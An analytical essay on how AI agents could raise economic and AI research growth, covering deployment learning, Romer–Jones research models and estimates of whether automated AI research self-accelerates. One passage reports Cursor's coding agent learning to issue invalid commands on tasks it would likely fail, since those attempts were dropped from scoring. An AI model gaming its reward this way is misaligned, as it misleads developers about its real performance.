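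An autonomous agent's record covers a whole sequence of actions and often the final result, such as whether the program ran, while an accepted suggestion shows that a programmer liked one edit. Agents can also make more attempts because they do not have to wait for a person between steps, but they get fewer human reactions along the way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, also at Cursor, expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, since users will judge a complete outcome.

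Lessons also spread faster among agents than among people, because developers can train a shared model once and copy it to every agent, while an experienced worker has to teach each colleague. A hundred agents collect as much experience in one day as a single agent would in a hundred days, and all of them can benefit from the next version. Non-agentic AI shares this advantage, since every user of Tab also gets the new model.

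### Agents trained on their own work

The clearest measurements of learning from deployment come from robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pooled the attempts of up to 96 two-armed robots on five tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box. The robots started with a model trained on human demonstrations and corrections, then learned only from their own attempts, which operators marked as successes or failures. The training method gave more weight to moments in successful attempts that resembled what a robot was doing shortly before it failed.

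Average success across the tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3% in tests on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. On phone packing, it rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People operating the robots by remote control succeeded 75% of the time on that task. The gain depended heavily on the amount of experience. When each robot collected data for the same length of time, a fleet of 16 reached 86.7% on phone packing, but a fleet of eight ended up below the starting model. A small deployer could therefore get no benefit from a loop that works well for a large one, much like the new firm at the bottom of the S-curve.

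A large drop in errors can bring a much smaller rise in output. With 96 robots, failures on phone packing fell by 92%, but phones packed per attempt rose by only 24%. Further training could add less than 2% to output per attempt, though faster work or less supervision could still raise productivity.

For customer service, the best evidence comes from Keeta, a food-delivery platform owned by the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta had been using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to handle complaints in seven regions. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta trained its own smaller model to replace GPT-5.4. The first version learned from records of the existing service. Then AI reviewers looked for failures in the new model's conversations with customers, identified the first wrong decision in each and wrote a correction for training.

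Five rounds of training between August and October 2026 cut the share of test conversations with a confirmed error from 6.4% to 2.0%, compared with 4.6% for GPT-5.4. Customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4 to 1.7 points above it, a statistical tie. Full replacement would cut the cost per order handled by 70.5%, mainly because the smaller model is cheaper to run. The test had only 559 conversations, so the number with errors fell from about 36 to 11. Errors rose in the second round, and the last round accounted for almost half of the total improvement.

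That last round used 280 corrected failures, which Keeta needed real traffic to find. Such a small dataset was enough to learn from, which weakens the claim that whoever has the most data must win, at least in a narrow job with clear rules. The loop also depended on a more capable external model, which did the reviewing and wrote the corrections.

Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, more quickly, but the gains are smaller. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can release a version trained on user reactions as often as every five hours. In a test against the previous version, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Training on live use also taught the agent some bad habits. It learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded attempts that contained one.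 Cursor had to correct the scoring before more training on live use could help.

None of these studies ran long enough to establish an effect on the growth rate. They measured at most a few months of improvement, on tasks where the success rate cannot exceed 100%. The same method could keep producing gains if deployers continue to move their agents to new and harder tasks.

### Buying or simulating the experience

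A rival without users can pay people to create training data. Farboodi and colleagues note that AI companies already hire lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to do this. They expect the practice to last only until AI can do the tasks itself, after which the data will come from the work. The leader would then get its data as a by-product, while the follower would have to pay for it. This may still be worthwhile for the follower if a few hundred well-chosen examples are enough.

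Keeta already had records of conversations that GPT-5.4 had handled, so it did not have to buy its first data. It matched the established system on customer satisfaction within 11 weeks of deploying its first version. An AI supplier whose customers keep such records cannot count on keeping its experience exclusive. Text that users publish can spread that experience further. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that GPT-3.5's training data included text that people had made with GPT-3 and shared online, and that future training data will include the records of agents.

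Simulation works best in software, where a developer can recreate the computer an agent works on and automatically check whether its code runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) trained a small open model on 2,338 ready-made programming tasks, without any users, and raised its success rate on separate tasks from 5% to between 13% and 16%. Cursor also relied heavily on simulation. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company built Composer 2.5 by further training the freely available Kimi 2.5 model on code and in a simulated working environment, and the resulting model ranked third on an index of coding agents. But Cursor also has data from its own users, so simulation alone may not have been enough.

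Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that people are harder to simulate than computers. At Keeta, the model scored better in simulated conversations after the first round of training, but it fell further behind GPT-5.4 in satisfaction among real customers, with the gap widening from 4.6 to 8.0 points. Customer ratings were sparse, so chance may explain part of the change. Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely their simulated customers resemble real ones. A competitor that trained only in simulation could have the same problem and would have no customer ratings with which to detect it.

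## Faster research in ordinary industries

Learning from use mostly stops raising productivity once people and AI systems do a job about as well as anyone can. Research can raise that limit by adding new products and methods. If agents raise the growth rate in an ordinary industry such as farming, medicine or chipmaking, they will most likely do it through research.

Ideas also differ from machines because they are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once without using them up. Many factories can use the recipe for a new alloy at the same time, for example, while a drill serves one worker at a time and wears out. Charles Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reviews models built on this property and finds that a larger population generally raises either the long-run growth rate of income or its long-run level. Agents would add to the research workforce, so they could also raise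 either the growth rate or the level.

### Romer against Jones

In Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. If a thousand researchers raise productivity by 1% this year, they will raise it by 1% every year after that. Two thousand would raise it by 2% a year, so permanently doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate.

Jones (1995) argued that the experience of industrialised countries contradicts this, because research had expanded enormously without a matching rise in growth. In his modified version of Romer's model, research still drives growth, but the long-run rate depends on factors such as population growth, which limits how fast the number of researchers can keep rising.

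A single equation covers both models:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as total factor productivity or the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is its increase per year. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets how productive research is. The exponent λ measures how much more is discovered when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. Research difficulty, β, measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

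Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ · R^λ / A^β

Romer's model has β = 0 and λ = 1, so growth depends only on R. If β is above zero, each advance in A lowers the growth that a given research effort produces, and a constant number of researchers brings ever slower growth. Steady growth requires R^λ to rise as fast as A^β, which means that

g = λ × (growth rate of R) / β

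Now suppose agents multiply research effort by m once, after which R grows at its old rate. The growth rate immediately rises by a factor of m^λ. Technology moves above its old path, further ideas become harder to find, and growth slows again. It is back at its old rate when A^β has also risen by a factor of m^λ. At that point technology is higher than it would have been by a factor of

m^(λ/β)

and it stays that much higher. The gain is a level effect, and its size depends on the ratio λ/β, the returns to research (r).

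### How large the gain is and how long it takes

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the most widely used estimates of β, with λ set to 1. They are 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, 1.1 for the sales of listed companies and 0.2 for computer chips. By these estimates, doubling research effort would eventually raise productivity in the whole economy by 23%, raise a typical listed company's sales by 88%, and multiply the number of transistors on a chip by 32.

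The table shows how these gains arrive, assuming that technology previously grew by 1.5% a year in the whole economy and by 35% a year in chips. All figures compare technology with where it would have been at those growth rates.

| Years after research effort doubles | Whole economy if Romer is right (β = 0) | Whole economy with β = 3.4 | Chips with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +8% | +6% | 3.6 times |
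| 10 | +16% | +10% | 7.7 times |
| 20 | +35% | +16% | 17 times |
| 50 | +112% | +21% | 30 times |
| Eventually | No limit | +23% | 32 times |

With β at 3.4, just over half of the eventual gain arrives in about 14 years. Productivity growth jumps from 1.5% to 3% at first, is still above 2% after ten years and falls to 1.8% after twenty. In chips, progress after two decades is still five percentage points a year faster than before. An observer with ten years of national data would have to distinguish a gain of 10% from one of 16%, while recessions and other new technologies also affected the figures.

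The difference is even harder to detect if the research premium is 20% instead of 100%. If agents make American researchers 20% more productive, growth initially rises from 1.5% to 1.8% in both models. Ten years later, productivity is 3.0% higher if Romer is right and 2.3% higher if β is 3.4. With β at 3.4, the gain eventually levels off at 5.5%, or about 8% once reinvestment has added more capital. In that case, a 20% premium in research raises the whole economy's output much less than a 20% premium in production, which raises it by 20% before any reinvestment. In chips, the same research premium would eventually multiply the number of transistors by 2.5.

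A growth effect might also be small. If Romer is right, a country with the 20% research premium would grow 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, and would need more than 350 years to go from a quarter of world output to half.

American history shows how long temporary growth can last. For decades, the share of resources going to research and the time people spent in education both rose. Such changes should cause a burst of growth that then fades, but American income per head appeared to grow at a steady long-run rate. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) argues that research and education rose steadily enough for one burst to follow another. In later work, Jones estimates that population growth, the only lasting source of growth in his model, accounts for about 20% of American growth since 1950. Better education, a better allocation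 of talent and other resources, and a rising share of resources going to research account for over 80%. These improvements can't continue forever, so most of the growth of the past 75 years may have been a long series of one-time increases in the level of income.

### Measuring research difficulty

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as growth divided by the number of researchers. For the whole economy, they used total factor productivity growth as the measure of growth. They divided the country's spending on research, software and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired.

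On this measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. If β were zero, productivity growth would have risen by the same factor. Growth instead fell by more than 40%. Bloom and colleagues therefore find that research productivity dropped by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

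Research productivity could be stable in each field even if national figures show a decline, for example if the extra researchers had spread over a growing number of products. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single technologies. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for corn, soybeans, wheat and new drugs, and at more than 85% of the listed companies they studied. But one of two measures for cotton rose, and cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive after that.

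Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have the lowest β, because β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate of progress. In chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%, which gives a β of about 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while productivity grew by only 1.5%. Bloom and colleagues think companies kept adding chip researchers because demand for better chips grew so fast.

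The estimates of β assume that λ is 1, but the size of the level effect hardly depends on that assumption. When Bloom and colleagues set λ to 0.75, research productivity in the whole economy fell by 4.1% a year instead of 5.3%. This slower decline implies a lower β, so doubling research effort would still raise productivity by a little over 20%.

The main criticism of the measure is that it combines finding ideas with turning them into growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separated the two using 45 years of data on the patents of all American firms. Patents per unit of research input have risen, and firms whose patenting grows faster still see faster growth in labour productivity. But the average growth of firms, after accounting for their patents, has declined. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach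 a similar view from data on American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. They estimate that the return on an extra dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s, and doubt that companies would have kept raising their research budgets if research productivity had been falling by 8% to 10% a year.

This criticism matters for what agents could achieve. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right about the cause, the obvious remedy is more and better researchers, which AI could supply. If the problem is instead in turning patents into growth, many more AI-made inventions might change little. The estimated gain of 23% does not depend on who is right, because it comes from comparing research effort directly with growth, without counting patents. But it assumes that past constraints will limit growth to the same degree in future, and agents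 might ease one constraint but not the other.

More fundamentally, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. If a new idea adds as many dollars to income as an earlier one did, it adds a smaller percentage, because income is now higher. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they are asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for a contest between two countries or firms, because their relative positions depend on percentage growth.

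### What would make the effect last

Growth stays higher only if research effort, R, keeps growing faster than before. Each extra percentage point of growth in R adds λ/β points to productivity growth, or about 0.3 points for the whole economy. If new versions of agents made researchers another 10% more productive every year, productivity growth would be almost three points higher for as long as the improvements continued.

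Automating a growing share of research tasks could have the same effect. Suppose a research project requires many tasks in fixed proportions, and people do half of them. If agents take over half of what people do, the same researchers can focus on the remaining quarter and complete twice as many projects, provided there are enough agents to keep up. This doubles research effort once, which raises productivity by 23% in the long run. But if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 5% every year, research effort grows five percentage points a year faster, and productivity growth is 1.5 points higher. This could continue for decades, since people's share would take 14 years to fall from one half to a quarter, and 78 years to fall to 1%.

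The effect stops if some tasks cannot be automated. Aghion and colleagues apply their model of bottleneck tasks to research as well as production, and find that such tasks can prevent explosive growth in both. For example, a drug company whose agents propose a thousand new molecules a day still has to wait for clinical trials.

Agents may also allow a country to turn extra output into extra research. When people do the research, a richer country can't hire many more researchers with the same share of its income, because their wages have risen too. The price of an agent need not rise with wages. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) models an economy that spends a fixed share of its output on research, so that better technology pays for more research. In this model, long-run growth depends on population growth, and more efficient research raises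 only the long-run level of output, though it can have large effects in the meantime.

Counting reinvestment, a 1% rise in A eventually raises output by 1.5%. If agents do all the research at a constant price and the country spends a fixed share of output on them, research effort also rises by 1.5%. With this feedback, the estimates for the whole economy imply that doubling the agents' research productivity raises A by 44% instead of 23%. Growth would accelerate on its own only if β were below 1.5, and for the whole economy it is more than twice that. AI software may be different, because the technology being improved also does the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the same equation to this case and finds that growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

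### AI in corporate research

The best evidence on AI and patents covers the period before chatbots. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu studied 2,600 listed American firms between 2011 and 2021, using records of when each firm first installed an AI product, such as a machine-learning platform. Of these, 518 adopted AI, the earliest in 2016. Three years after adoption, they filed 19.1% more patents relative to firms that had not adopted, and other inventors cited their patents more often.

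The adopters had not been pulling ahead before they adopted AI. The result also held when Acharya and colleagues used firms' old recruiting ties to universities strong in AI, as Babina and colleagues had done. But the adopters also increased their research spending and hired more inventors, so part of the rise comes from doing more research. Output per inventor rose as well, which suggests AI also made research more productive. The new patents drew on a wider range of fields, and a larger share built on technology the firm already had.

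Total factor productivity at the adopters was about 8.9% higher after adoption, relative to non-adopters. This figure is an average over the years after adoption, so it can't show whether productivity rose once or kept climbing. If 19% more patents meant 19% more research effort in the whole economy, productivity would eventually be roughly 5% higher. The tools in this study were non-agentic AI that made predictions, or helped people build systems that do, so how much agents would add in corporate research remains unmeasured.

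More research output does not necessarily mean more knowledge. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a study in which natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied narrowed by nearly 5%. The paper's own model gives a reason companies might also make many small advances. In this model, a firm innovates by combining two existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields fails more often but advances knowledge further when it works. A successful firm has a monopoly until someone else's innovation replaces it.

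Automating research tasks helps with all combinations, and with distant ones most. It also helps every competitor, so monopolies end sooner. A radical innovation shortens its own monopoly further, because it opens up new opportunities for rivals. Beyond a certain degree of automation, firms therefore go back to safer, smaller steps. In the main simulation, this happens when AI does about 80% of research tasks. Knowledge still grows faster with every further task automated, because innovations arrive more often. With other assumptions, firms become more cautious from 25% onwards, and the growth of knowledge peaks at about 70% and then slows.

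These percentages rest on illustrative assumptions, not data, so they don't establish 70% as a safe limit. The model also omits the rising difficulty of finding new ideas that Bloom and colleagues measured. A constant number of research firms can sustain constant growth in it, as in Romer's model, so automation changes the model's growth rate permanently. If ideas do get harder to find, the same shift towards small steps would lower the level of technology but not the long-run growth rate. Aghion and colleagues warn that if some research steps still need people, and AI makes it easier to take business from whoever innovated last, people may invest less in innovation, and growth could slow or even end.

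### Research that a firm keeps and research that rivals can use

Nonrival ideas help the world economy, but they make it harder for any one firm to gain a lead. If firm A's agents discover a better method and firm B can use it immediately, A gains no market share. A gains on B only through what it can keep to itself, for example by patents or secrecy.

A firm can also gain at its rivals' expense. Acharya and colleagues found that productivity at firms without AI fell as others adopted it. After accounting for these losses and the small number of adopters, they estimate that AI added only about 0.6% to total productivity in a typical year after adoption. Competition may explain the losses. If so, the 8.9% advantage overstates what AI research contributes to the economy, but it is still the relevant figure for a firm that wants to outgrow its competitors.

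The knowledge a firm keeps to itself also loses value when a rival finds something better. Ando and colleagues treat this knowledge as a stock that grows through research and loses a fixed percentage to obsolescence each year. They conclude that obsolescence must have become much faster since 1990, since they see no other explanation for such high returns on research. A firm that adds 10 units a year and loses 10% of its stock ends up with 100 units. If agents double its research, the stock rises to 200 and stays there, with half of the increase occurring in about seven years. At an obsolescence rate of 30%, half of the increase takes about two years. Even research that nobody can copy therefore has only a level effect for a firm, unless the firm keeps increasing its research.

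If the rivals also double their research and this doubles the obsolescence rate to 20%, the firm's stock returns to its original 100 units. The stock of a competitor that keeps its research at the old level falls to 50.

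## AI that speeds up AI research

AI research produces systems that can do part of the next round of research themselves, whereas crop research produces better crops that cannot. If a laboratory finds a way to run its agents on half the computing power, it can run twice as many on the same chips and have the extra agents look for further efficiency gains. Non-agentic AI can also contribute to this feedback loop, but people have to act on its answers, so the size of the staff limits the pace of research.

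Better AI leads to more research, which leads to better AI, but this loop doesn't necessarily accelerate, because new ideas also get harder to find. Whether it accelerates depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the research equation, r equals λ/β.

### When each improvement pays for the next

Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research, and a lucky discovery doubles its efficiency. Research effort then doubles too. With r at 0.8, this eventually brings another 0.8 of a doubling, which raises research effort again and brings a further 0.64, then 0.51, and so on. Together the gains come to

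1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

doublings. The laboratory's AI ends up 32 times as efficient as it would have been without the discovery, which is a large level effect. With r at 1.2, the later gains are 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and so on, and the sum has no limit. The laboratory then has a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

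When r is just below 1, small differences in it matter a great deal. The same discovery leads to two doublings in total if r is 0.5, but ten if r is 0.9, a gain of about a thousandfold. A laboratory could therefore pull very far ahead without any lasting effect on growth.

The sum leaves out how long the gains take. The table shows these times for a laboratory where the number of chips is constant, AI does all the research, researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

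| Doublings of efficiency | Years with r = 0.8 | Years with r = 1 | Years with r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 164 | 20 | 8.3 |
| Unlimited | Never | Never | 9.2 |

When r is 1.2, the acceleration is slow at first. The fifth doubling still takes more than seven months, so an outsider would need several years of data to tell the last column from steady growth. No real laboratory could reach the mathematical limit in the bottom row, because efficiency has physical limits and r would fall below 1 as AI approached them.

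Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) cites human population growth as a historical case of r above 1. More people grew more food and thought of better ways to grow it. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion.

For software, researchers estimate r from past growth rates. When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so if both triple every year, r is 1. Forethought gave central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. It estimated about a 50% chance that software research alone could sustain an acceleration, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

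### Tasks and efficiency with a constant number of chips

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo one of the world's best AI researchers. His model splits AI's contribution into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research each unit of computing power yields on those tasks. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay constant.

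If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back. When AI can do a share a of the tasks, even unlimited computing power multiplies research effort by at most

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With a at 90%, the limit is tenfold if research needs all tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), and about 370-fold at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61.

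If only capability improves, the lab must spread the same computing power over more tasks. It gains no extra AI researchers, and its total effort cannot exceed what its people and chips supply together. Progress therefore accelerates only if the returns on both efficiency and capability exceed 1.

Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency and finds that the computing power needed for a given result fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of the two continuously compounded growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

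The estimate for capability starts from the time horizon, a measure by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of this growth to better software rather than more computing power. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

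Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the literature. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, since the ranges only reflect how much published estimates vary.

The estimates differ most on efficiency. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The lowest of the four pooled estimates is about 9% a year, because it counts only improvements that help at every scale of training. The study behind it accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. If 9% is the right rate for a laboratory that cannot add chips, its efficiency returns are about 0.1, and the feedback loop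 adds very little.

Tadepalli's central estimate may also be too high, because it counts only staff as research effort. Laboratories have been adding computing power for experiments at least as quickly as staff. If total research inputs tripled each year, the same efficiency data would give returns of 0.84. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out experiments, which could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. But the estimate could also be too low, because the model treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only a gain in efficiency.

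### What one more point of capability has to add

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to three links. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of the strengths of these links is greater than 1.

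One estimate measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past data, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The estimate sets the returns to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, research effort has to double with every 4.5 points, or rise by about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

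The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. If productivity quadruples over 16 points, it doubles every eight points, or grows about 9% per point. At that rate the product is 0.56, and a one-time doubling of efficiency would lead to 2.3 doublings in total, or roughly a fivefold gain.

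Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the rate would be only 4% per point. But 9% is an average, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 17% per point, above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper cites one estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. If research inputs still only tripled, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. The paper's finding that AI research has not yet reached a self-sustaining acceleration is therefore a reasonable best guess, but other published numbers would reverse it.

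A loop that passes the threshold can later fall back below it. Suppose agents can improve only one of two processes that each use half of the computing power for a new model. Even if they eliminate the computing power their half needs, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results a computer can check easily, such as making a program run faster.

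Improving training data may be one of the slower parts of AI research. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If agents can redesign models but not find or create better data, they can speed up only the smaller part of this progress. But agents can filter data and build training exercises, and results from small models may not apply to the largest ones.

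### Adding chips and money

The argument so far has assumed a constant number of chips, but the world's total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this growth in the loop. In the model, better AI helps design better chips, which run more AI. Better AI and better chips also raise economic output, which pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if none of them would do so alone.

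AI that speeds up AI research makes accelerating growth much easier to reach. In a simulation based on recent trends, modeled growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research, even though automation in other sectors reaches only 5%. Alternatively, 13% automation across all sectors is enough. Bottleneck tasks do not prevent acceleration as long as automation advances fast enough.

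Chips make such a difference partly because research on them has been so productive. Bloom and colleagues' research difficulty of 0.2 implies an r of 5 for chips. Forethought suggests lowering this to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and then somewhat further, though still comfortably above 1, because chips may be approaching physical limits. It also suggests combining loops by adding their values of r. If software research had an r of 0.8 and the chip loop contributed 0.4, the total would be 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1.

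Cunningham and colleagues also give a condition that includes economic loops, though they have not yet estimated it. With their figures for the other links, and if two thirds of research spending goes on computing, the condition would hold if each extra point of capability raised the money available for chips by at least about 4%. A single AI company could plausibly achieve this, since revenue at such companies has roughly tripled each year, which is well over 4% per point if better AI caused most of the growth.

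If each point had raised world output by 4%, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 would have nearly doubled it. Actual growth has been nowhere near that. AI companies have instead paid for chips largely with outside investors' money. Investors can't keep increasing their share of spending on AI forever, so this loop will weaken if output does not grow faster.

The three models therefore address different questions. Tadepalli asks whether better software can sustain an acceleration on its own, as do Cunningham and colleagues. Both put the returns to research close to 1, so small changes in the data reverse their results. Davidson and colleagues treat chips and money as products of the loop, which strengthens it but also makes the outcome depend on factories, power plants and investors, which all respond more slowly than software.

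They also treat bottlenecks differently. Tadepalli assumes the share of research tasks left to people keeps shrinking at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues use the reported productivity of real researchers, which already reflects today's bottlenecks but may be a poor guide to next year's.

### How much research can run at the same time

The models above assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement, and some steps can't begin until others finish.

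AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but can't make each run arbitrarily short. If an agent needs the result of each week-long experiment to design the next, ten experiments take ten weeks, however many agents the laboratory has. The agents also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's work.

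Agents are probably easier to coordinate than people, because a new agent can start with everything its colleagues know and all of them can share code and experiment records directly. Trammell expects the switch from human to automated research to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but he expects that number to remain limited.

Progress after that jump depends on how fast the tools for working in parallel improve, such as simulators that replace slow tests and software that coordinates teams of agents. If the tools keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the outcome depends on r, as before. If they improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress accelerates more gradually. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise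 the growth rate without making it keep rising.

We can't tell from past estimates of r which of these will happen. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to use them, so the limit would hardly show in historical data. He proposes giving ever larger teams of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. In his model, too, an r below 1 rules out an explosion.

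### Measurements from the laboratories

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising (Favaro and Wright, 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Tadepalli explains that Favaro and Wright divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how automated each was. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings.

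This rapid rise suggests that the range of research tasks AI can do is widening quickly, as Tadepalli's capability condition requires. But it doesn't measure r, because it covers who does the research and not how much progress it brings. Even if the 26% took no staff time, the same people could complete only 35% more projects (1 divided by 0.74).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring progress itself. METR spent 11 weeks examining performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building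 AI*.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) offers another explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later. If so, the doubling reflects a new training method and is weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

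Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the faster progress should raise estimates of the loop's strength whether or not AI caused it. If AI did, more capable AI adds more to research than he had thought, and if not, research effort brings more progress than he had thought. The argument for the second case is weaker if reasoning training was a one-time breakthrough, because past effort would then look more productive than later effort would be.

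Even if AI did double the pace of progress, r could still be above or below 1, because a level effect also speeds up progress at first. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year as staff and chips grow, and λ and β are both 1. If agents then double research effort once, progress at first runs at twice its normal pace, but it is only 20% above normal after one year and 6% after two. AI research moves so fast that a level effect would become apparent within two years, compared with decades in the wider economy. But the agents keep improving, so a researcher also has to measure how much they add to research effort each year.

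*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, and no strongly diminishing returns. Davidson thinks this rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already prevents extra research labour from helping. He thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later.

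OpenAI's data show a much sharper break. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

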